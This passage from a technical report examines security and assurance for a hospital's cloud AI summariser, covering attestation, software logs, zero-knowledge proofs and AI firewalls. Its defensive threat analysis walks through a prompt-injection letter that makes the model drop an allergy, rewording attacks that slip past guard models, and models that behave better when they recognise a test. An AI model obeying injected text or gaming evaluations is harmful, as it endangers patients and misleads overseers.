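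The roadmap also promised an £11 million innovation fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If the money came out of the £11 million, only £500,000 is left for anyone else. The centre is supposed to develop reliable ways to measure AI systems and to help companies test new assurance tools.

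None of this evidence covers changes made to a model after its assessment. In December 2026, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* called for moving from one-off assessments to continuous monitoring.

### What defence and security buyers report

Government bodies that handle secrets face a more severe version of the hospital's problem. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on official guidance and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Intelligence agencies mostly test AI themselves, because they adopted it before there was much of a market for assurance. The armed forces lack the staff to do everything in-house. The police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

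Buyers told Karner and colleagues that they struggle to judge assurance firms because nobody certifies the firms, so they often adapt their own procedures instead. Some regard a vendor's safety claims as the vendor grading itself. The assurance firms often can't see the training data or learn how the client will use the system. One interviewee suggested that government should set the criteria, let contractors test against them and then validate the results. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the secrecy problem is inherent in the work, and more certificates won't solve it because even a certified auditor needs access to something the client wants to hide.

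### Publishing every version of the software

Attestation can show the hospital a hash of the software on a server, but the hospital also needs to know what that software does. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 post, gives an example of the danger: a new version of a cloud AI service could start recording sensitive user data, and no researcher would be able to detect it. A public software log makes such a change visible:

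1. Before the operator uses a new version, it adds the version's hash to a public log and, ideally, publishes the software too.
2. When a user's device connects, the server sends an attestation report.
3. The device looks for the reported hash in the log and refuses to send any data if it isn't there.
4. Researchers download the listed versions and inspect them.

The operator can still write a version that copies every patient record, but it has to publish that version before any device will use it.

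The log also has to be hard to rewrite. A common solution is a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a version is among a million entries, the log operator supplies about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing, and the device uses them to recompute the root. A dishonest log operator could still show the hospital one root and researchers another, so people have to compare the roots they receive.

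### What Apple and Meta let outsiders inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's 2024 commitment to publish every software image it uses in production, including the operating system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log of releases, download one, start it in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it works.

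In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel TDX. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from TDX servers, so relying on Intel alone would be risky. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the most sensitive components uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, and all the hardware in use is listed in a public-style ledger that nobody can rewrite. Apple promised to publish this software too and give researchers access to live servers, but said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

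Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, summarises WhatsApp messages in TEEs on AMD and Nvidia chips. Cloudflare keeps the log, so the two companies would have to cooperate to hide an entry. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says the log covers model weights as well as programs. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says the log also includes hashes of the prompts given to the model. Since a log keeps old versions with known flaws, Meta's servers also check expiry dates, using a clock the hypervisor can't change.

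Apple seems to give outsiders more evidence they can check than Meta does. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to release its software images too, but Trail of Bits' security audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), listed the difficulty of reproducing them as an obstacle to outside review. If researchers can't build the published source code and get the same hash, they have to study the machine code, which takes much longer.

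The audit also found problems that no log would reveal. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the chip had measured the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used that file to load code that copied messages, and the hash would still have matched the log. In another, attestation reports contained no random number, so an attacker who broke into one server could have reused its report indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed.

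A log that contains only hashes lets researchers confirm that everyone gets the same program, but not check what the program does. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes such a log for Google's own service, whose servers Google checked against internal reference values. Outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though this was planned. Outsiders depended on a 100-person-day audit by NCC Group (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the audit's findings included a timing signal that could identify users under some conditions, although Google considered the risk low.

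### Testing a model without seeing it

An evaluator has good reason to hide its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. The developer wants to hide the weights from the evaluator. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose putting both inside a TEE that neither party can read:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. An attestation report shows that the key belongs to that TEE.
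2. The developer encrypts the weights for this key and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with the test questions and code.
3. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The chip signs a report that contains hashes of the model, the test and the score, and the TEE publishes the report in a log.
5. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights have the same hash and signs a report that links each reply to the score.

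The last step gives the hospital what a certificate can't, which is evidence that today's summary came from the model that took the test.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. With Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, which is 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's text compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside a TEE.) Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost to fall to about five times the normal price on GPUs that support confidential computing.

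The model's weights were compressed to four bits each so that it would fit into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the full version scored 58.9%. The full version could also read longer inputs, so compression may not explain the whole gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the developer deploys the full version, a hospital using it is relying on the compressed version's score.

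The hospital also has to trust the TEE's maker. In the prototype this was AWS, which also ran the machines, so a hospital that distrusts its cloud provider would gain little. The developer could repeat the test on several makers' chips and let everyone choose which result to believe. But each TEE would then hold both the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

A signed score is also only as reliable as the test. Even with a genuine signature, the score will be misleading if the developer guessed the questions or if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

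### Attesting to training as well as tests

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to most stages of a model's life cycle, from preparing the training data to answering a user. It runs each operation in a confidential VM with an Nvidia H100, hashes the inputs and outputs, and has the chip sign the hashes. The resulting reports can form a chain. One report might show that a certain dataset and an old model produced a new model, and the next that the new model wrote a particular reply. A regulator could check the chain without seeing the data or the weights.

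Large datasets make this harder because they don't fit into protected memory. The operator could swap a record on the disk after the software hashed the file but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as training reads it. But training reads records in random order, and a normal chain of hashes would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M turns each record's hash into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the toy prime 101 and the numbers 12, 35 and 60, the result is 51 in any order. If the operator changes a record so that 35 becomes 36, the result is 64. Each hash also includes the record's position, so the operator can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 3.

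The abstract puts the overhead at under 11% for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues calculated this as a share of the longer time, though, and the increase over the normal time is larger:

| Operation | Normal time | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Testing it on MMLU, data on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
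| A session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Preparing a small dataset, data on disk | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| A single prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights takes most of the extra time for a single prompt, but this is needed only once in a longer session. The normal times already include the overhead of running in a TEE. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with a formal verification tool, but they exclude physical attacks and side channels. Someone who extracted a chip's attestation key could still sign a false history for a model.

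### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a reply came from a particular model, and the secret is the model's weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that hides them but fits no other weights. It could be the root of a Merkle tree with some secret random numbers mixed in.
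2. The server runs the model on the hospital's prompt and keeps all the intermediate results.
3. The proving software rewrites the run as equations, such as "this number is the sum of these products". If the server used other weights and got a different reply, at least one equation fails.
4. The software encodes the equations in polynomials and produces a short proof that they all hold. Random numbers in the proof hide the weights.
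5. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, its prompt and the reply.

The proof can be short because one random check almost always exposes a false claim about polynomials. Suppose a server claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 5x + 7. At x = 10, the left side is 156 and the right side is 157, so the claim is false. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the checker picks one of 2^128 points at random, a false claim has at most about a 1 in 3 × 10^32 chance of passing.

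*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model's computation separately, so that many machines can share the work. The prover publishes a hash of the numbers that pass between layers, which lets the verifier check that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Each layer's proof takes about 6.9 kilobytes, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model.

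Proofs for larger models take minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the hospital's model would need about 65 minutes per proof. At that rate, proving 500 summaries a day would take about 23 machines running around the clock.

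The hospital could instead demand proofs for a random sample of replies, as long as the cloud company has to commit to every reply before it learns which ones the hospital will check. If the company used a cheaper model for 10% of replies, demanding 30 proofs would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

The same paper proposes a much faster protocol that checks only sampled paths through the network. Committing to a run takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking it takes 12.4. However, the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the actual weights, which a developer with a secret model may not accept. Sampling can also miss a small change outside the sampled paths.

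Researchers are also working on proofs of how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are partly estimates, and each is for a single challenge of 512 tokens, not a whole training run. In models with just over a billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64% of the time, so non-linear steps are a bottleneck here, as they are in homomorphic encryption.

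A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital check that the server hasn't secretly run a smaller model, without having to trust AMD, Intel or Nvidia. But the server still reads the hospital's prompt, and the proof identifies the model's weights but doesn't show that they are any good. If a hidden line in a referral letter makes the model leave an allergy out of its summary, the proof will still be valid.

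| Evidence | What it guarantees | What the hospital must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | One version met a standard when a laboratory tested it | The laboratory, and whoever installs and updates the product | Six months to a year under the Common Criteria |
| Organisational audit | Staff followed the company's controls in the records sampled | The auditor, and the records the company supplied | Fees and staff time for every audit |
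| Management-system certificate | The company has procedures for managing AI | The certifier, and the staff who apply the procedures | Fees and staff time |
| Public software log with attestation | The server started with a listed version | The chip maker, the log's operator and the people who inspect the software | Publication of every version, plus reviews such as the 100 person-days for Google |
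| Attestable Audits | A particular model got a particular score | The TEE's maker and the quality of the test | 48 times the GPU price in the prototype, perhaps five times on suitable GPUs |
| PAL\*M | An operation turned certain inputs into certain outputs | Intel and Nvidia, and everyone with physical access to the server | Up to 13% more time for common operations, but three times as long for a single prompt |
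| Zero-knowledge proof | A reply came from the weights the developer committed to | The cryptography and the proving software | 388 seconds per run for seven billion weights |

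## Combining the tools in one deployment

The hospital needs several of these tools at once because each covers only part of a referral letter's route. Suppose the developer runs its model and an AI firewall in the same confidential VM on the cloud company's GPUs. A clerk on the ward uploads a letter and asks for a summary.

### From the ward to the GPU and back

Much of the security work happens before the clerk logs in. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. Each group of programs gets its own small confidential VM, which downloads encrypted programs and unpacks them inside protected memory. The VM then sends its CPU and GPU attestation reports to an outside key broker. An attestation service, sometimes with help from Intel or Nvidia, checks the reports against a list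 of known-good measurements. If they match, the broker releases the key to the model's weights. In the hospital's case, the developer should run the broker, because otherwise the cloud company could approve its own machines.

| Step | Tool in force | Who holds the key | Who could still see or change the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk logs in and uploads the letter | Physical security key, access by role, disk encryption | The clerk has the security key; the hospital's IT department manages the disk key | The clerk, IT administrators and malware on the computer; the letter's sender could have changed it earlier |
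| 2. The computer checks the VM's attestation report and sends the letter | TLS connection that ends inside the VM | The computer and the VM share a temporary key | Nobody on the way can read it, but the cloud company can block it and see its size and timing |
| 3. The firewall reads the letter | Encrypted memory, guard model | The CPU | The software in the VM, and so whoever wrote it; someone with a device at the memory modules |
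| 4. The CPU passes the letter to the GPU | Encrypted link | The VM and the GPU share a temporary key | The same people as in step 3 |
| 5. The model writes the summary | The GPU's confidential mode | The VM has the weight key from the developer's broker | The software in the VM; instructions in the letter can also change the summary |
| 6. The firewall checks the summary and the VM returns it | Guard model, then the same TLS connection | As in steps 2 and 3 | As in steps 2 and 3 |
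| 7. A doctor reads the summary | Access by role | The hospital | Staff who may open the patient's record |

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because Nvidia's design doesn't cover network connections, so the application has to set up its own. If the TLS connection ended at a gateway outside the VM, the cloud company could read every letter there, even if the VM's memory encryption was working. The design also doesn't prevent bugs in the application, or stop the cloud company from switching the VM off.

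### Three attacks on the same request

A thief might get the clerk's password through a fake login page. If the hospital requires only a password, the thief passes every later check, because the connection is properly encrypted and the VM is genuine. A physical security key would keep the thief out. Without one, role-based access control limits the thief to the records the clerk may open, and a log may record that the clerk's account opened 300 of them at three in the morning. A password stolen from one of the developer's engineers is less useful for getting the weights, because the broker also requires an attestation report. But if the engineer's account can edit the broker's policy, the thief can remove that requirement.

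A dishonest technician at the cloud company can do little from an administrator's console, because any memory they copy is encrypted and an altered VM doesn't get the key. They have a much better chance if they get a few minutes alone at the server with one of the memory devices that researchers have built for under $200. Only guards, cameras or an enclosure that erases the keys can then prevent the theft, and ordinary AI servers don't come with such an enclosure.

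In the third attack, a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of the summary. Encryption and attestation don't remove the instruction, so it reaches the model intact. The firewall may catch it, and limits on the model's tools would stop the model from emailing anyone, but the model could still write a summary without the allergy. The hospital can also have an ordinary program copy the letter's allergy section, unchanged, below each summary. This safeguard doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

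| Layer | Stolen clerk's password | Dishonest cloud technician | Poisoned letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security key at login | Stops a thief who has only the password | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| TLS | Does nothing | Stops eavesdropping on the network | Does nothing |
| Confidential VM with attestation | Does nothing | Stops copying through the hypervisor, but not a device at the memory modules | Does nothing |
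| Enclosure that erases keys | Does nothing | Can stop physical access to the memory | Does nothing |
| AI firewall | Does little, because the requests look normal | Does nothing | May catch the hidden line |
| Limits on records and tools | Reduce what the thief can reach | Do nothing | Prevent forbidden actions, but not a false summary |
| Logs | Can expose unusual activity | Can record console commands, but not a memory tap | Help to find affected patients |

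*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) has a similar table for five threats from models that anyone can download, including the removal of safeguards and the evasion of sanctions. It compares four layers (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability), and none deals with all five threats. Gomes lists no software measure against sanctions evasion. The table is one author's judgement of what each layer could do, not a test of working systems.

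### What each layer depends on

The broker's policy works only if attestation reports are accurate, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that meets every condition in the policy.

Attestation is only as reliable as the physical security of the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) makes the service provider responsible for preventing compromise of the hardware's root of trust. But a cloud company can guard only its own buildings, so the broker should also reject chips that aren't registered as being in them. Someone could still tamper with a registered server.

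The paper also explains that the top two of RAND's five security levels call for a TEE with protection against physical attacks and audited, signed code inside it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the security guarantees for their server TEEs, so those TEEs need additional protection to meet either level.

There are two other weak points outside the chips. The first is the list of known-good measurements, because someone who can add an entry can get altered software approved without forging a report. The second is the cloud service's control plane, the administration interfaces through which staff shut down, copy or reconfigure the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that staff can sometimes use it to change security policies too. An administrator who can tell the broker to release the key to any server doesn't need to break any encryption. It therefore makes sense to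 require a second person's approval for changes to the list and the policy, as well as for access to the weights.

These dependencies can also cause failures when nobody is attacking. If the attestation service is offline when a server restarts, the weights stay encrypted and the ward gets no summaries.

### Filtering text that others may not read

An AI firewall has to read the data that privacy tools hide. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) recommends both a gateway that logs users' requests and the model's replies, and confidential computing, which hides data from the data centre's operator. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the operator can't log requests and replies that confidential computing hides from it.

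The hospital can put the filter on the clerk's computer, on a gateway of its own that reads letters before encrypting them for the cloud, or inside the TEE:

| Position | What the filter reveals | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's computer | No patient data to anyone new, but someone with access to the computer can copy the filter and practise attacks on it | The clerk, the IT department or malware |
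| Hospital's gateway, before encryption for the cloud | All letters and summaries, to the gateway and its administrators | The IT department, or an intruder on the gateway |
| Inside the TEE | The text to the attested software, plus anything that software reports to the outside | The developer, by releasing new software with a different measurement |

The best position depends on whom the filter is for. The hospital wants to catch poisoned letters. The clerk has no reason to switch off a filter that does this, so the clerk's computer or the gateway is a suitable place for it. The developer wants to stop users from misusing the model and can't rely on a filter that those users control. A filter inside the TEE can serve both the hospital and the developer, because each can check the measurement to confirm that the approved filter is running.

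Even there, the hospital has to know what happens to flagged letters. A filter that reports only "blocked" reveals very little about a letter. But if the filter sends flagged text to the developer's staff for review, a false positive rate of 1% would expose about five harmless letters a day out of the hospital's 500.

Updating the filter is also difficult. If the measurement covers the filter's rules, every new rule changes the measurement, and the hospital has to approve the new measurement before sending more letters. If the VM loads the rules later, the developer can respond to a new attack within minutes, but the hospital can no longer tell from the measurement what the filter does. The settings file that auditors criticised in Meta's WhatsApp system created the same kind of gap. One compromise would be to let the VM load new rules only if they appear in a public log and can only allow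 or block text.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In a distillation attack, someone copies a model through its answers, and each question may look harmless until it is compared with thousands of others. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the boundary that keeps users' questions from the provider also protects the model's weights from theft. But the same boundary makes distillation harder for the provider to notice. The developer can still count requests and limit each account, although an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts.

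Homomorphic encryption worsens the conflict because even the software on the server can't read the letter. The hospital would have to filter the letter before encrypting it or use one of the experimental filters for encrypted text.

Confidential computing also makes chips harder to monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a GPU in confidential mode switches off its debugging and measurement features, such as performance counters, because they could leak data. A cloud company that wants to recognise training runs then has to rely on external signs such as power use.

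### Keeping records of private requests

Logs raise the same conflict. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, requires operators to log system and user actions so they can investigate incidents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want data owners to be able to verify that the system doesn't save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. A log with the full text of every letter would help investigators, but it would also create a second set of patient records that thieves could steal.

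ETSI's requirement covers actions, so the log may not need to contain the letters. It could record the account, the time, the patient's record number, the model's hash and the filter's decision. That would be enough to notice a clerk's account opening 300 records at night, but not to find poisoned letters. If the hospital discovered that someone had been adding hidden lines for 90 days, it would need to search the text of about 45,000 letters.

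The hospital already has the letters, so it makes sense for the hospital to keep that text. The VM can encrypt each log entry with the hospital's public key, so the cloud company can store the log without being able to read it. Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential computing similarly gives the data's owner control over what the system may log or retain. However, the developer then needs the hospital's help to investigate misuse.

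A regulator that doesn't trust the hospital to keep an honest log could hold signed hashes of the entries and demand a random sample later, as with the device that fingerprints a data centre's cables. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the owner then enter the sample into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. For the hospital, the answer might be the number of summaries, out of 200, that omitted an allergy mentioned in the letter. The proposal relies on repeated computation and cross-checks to make this environment trustworthy, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

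### Filters that miss the same attacks

Adding a second filter often helps less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the hospital has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 poisoned letters, the first misses 100. If the second filter's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attacks get through. If both filters fail on the same letters, all 100 get through and the second filter adds nothing. In general,

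share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Filters tend to fail together because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude, and each filter misses 2% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter still misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, the share that gets past both is

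0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

That is almost seven times the 1% expected from multiplying the two error rates. Two guard models trained on the same examples may do even worse, and an attacker can keep rewording a letter until it gets past both.

The hospital can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same test attacks and counting how many get past both. The test needs many attacks, because even if none of 200 gets past both filters, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters and either one can block a letter, up to 2% of harmless letters get blocked, or about ten a day.

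A second layer of a different kind, such as the rule that allows emails only to registered GPs, is usually better because it doesn't repeat a guard model's mistakes. But different kinds of layer can still share a weakness. If one administrator's account controls the firewall, the broker's policy and the logs, one stolen password can defeat all three.

When one layer depends on another, each added dependency increases the risk. The secrecy of the weights depends on the broker's policy, attestation and physical security. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year and any failure exposes the key, the chance of exposure that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

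### A data centre designed to resist states

RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure inference data centres combines the layers in one building. It targets Security Level 5, which Thiergart and colleagues define as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Its three main elements are strict partitions, one-way links and formal methods.

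Partitions divide the system into areas with separate permissions, so that breaking into the part that receives questions doesn't give an intruder the weights. Data diodes link the areas. A typical diode has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. This rules out ordinary internet connections, in which the receiver confirms what has arrived, so the sender has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

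A data centre that runs a model for users has to receive questions and send answers, so diodes alone can't keep the weights inside. An intruder who controls the sending side could disguise pieces of the model as answers. The partitions have to keep the weights away from the outgoing link, and a limit on outgoing data can slow any leak that gets past them.

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a component meets its specification. For the program that guards the outgoing link, a proof covers every possible message, while even a million tests cover only a sample. The proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification allows any text shorter than 3,000 bytes, a program that meets it will still let through weights disguised as text. Proofs are also much easier for small components, which fits RAND's preference for minimal, purpose-built features.

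RAND considers the technologies ready but recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. Its confidence is therefore based on the individual technologies, not on experience of attacks against a finished data centre.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices by starting with the losses they wanted to prevent and removing every step and feature they could do without. Their data centre tolerates delays, runs fixed software without networking and has very few people on site. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefits. Comer works at RAND, so the paper doesn't independently confirm RAND's design.

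| | RAND's design | What the hospital can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended attackers | The most capable states | Criminals, and cloud staff without physical access |
| Connections | Limited, with one-way links | Ordinary internet connections with TLS |
| Software | Fixed | Regular updates |
| Building | Purpose-built, with restricted access | The cloud company's ordinary data centre |
| Stage | Design | On sale |

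Cohere, which develops language models, already sells something close to the right-hand column. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, its Model Vault Encrypted runs models in a confidential VM on Intel or AMD chips, with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and an encrypted link between them. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The survey came from the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, so the figures may be too high.

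RAND's restrictions would suit some of the hospital's work, since a letter that nobody reads until the afternoon can wait. Fixed software would be a bigger problem, because the AI firewall needs updates as attackers change their methods. The hospital could still copy one idea by sending its logs through a data diode to a separate machine, so that an intruder on the main server couldn't use that link to delete them.

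Protecting a developer's know-how from nation-states is harder still. RAND's analysis of algorithmic insights warns that it could require limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. The lower levels of protection it describes mostly extend ordinary business security but still bring meaningful improvements.

### Matching the layers to a European standard

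Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, build on an analysis of 52 guidance documents and warn that such documents often overlap and sometimes conflict. So the hospital would do better to choose one framework and record where it falls short. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a good candidate because it is a finished standard, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis and the *Cyber AI Profile* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), both from NIST, came out as drafts.

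The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Layer | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and key broker | Developers shall protect confidential weights proportionately | The method, and who holds the key |
| Attestation and software logs | Developers shall publish hashes of model components they give to others | Whether anyone checks what a server is actually running |
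| AI firewall | Developers and operators shall design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | How many attacks a filter may miss |
| Limits on tools | Developers and operators shall give the system only the permissions it needs | How to enforce this when a model picks its own actions |
| Limits on requests | Developers shall protect their interfaces from attack, for example by limiting the rate of requests | The size of the limit |
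| Logs | Operators shall log system and user actions | Whether to include the text |
| Human approval | Developers and operators should make human oversight possible | Which actions need approval |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | None specific to physical tampering | The whole subject |

The standard is more useful as a checklist of duties than as a guide to buying tools. None of its provisions names confidential computing, and it requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives practical examples for the UK code on which the standard builds. One is a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments, which is less sensitive than summarising patient records.

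The standard's roles also fit some of the three parties better than others. The developer fits the "developer" role, and the hospital controls the data and may also count as a "system operator". A cloud company that only rents out GPUs doesn't clearly fit any role. The standard recommends that developers and operators use their contracts with cloud companies to support compliance. The hospital and the developer would therefore have to add their own terms to those contracts, covering access to attestation reports and who may open the servers.
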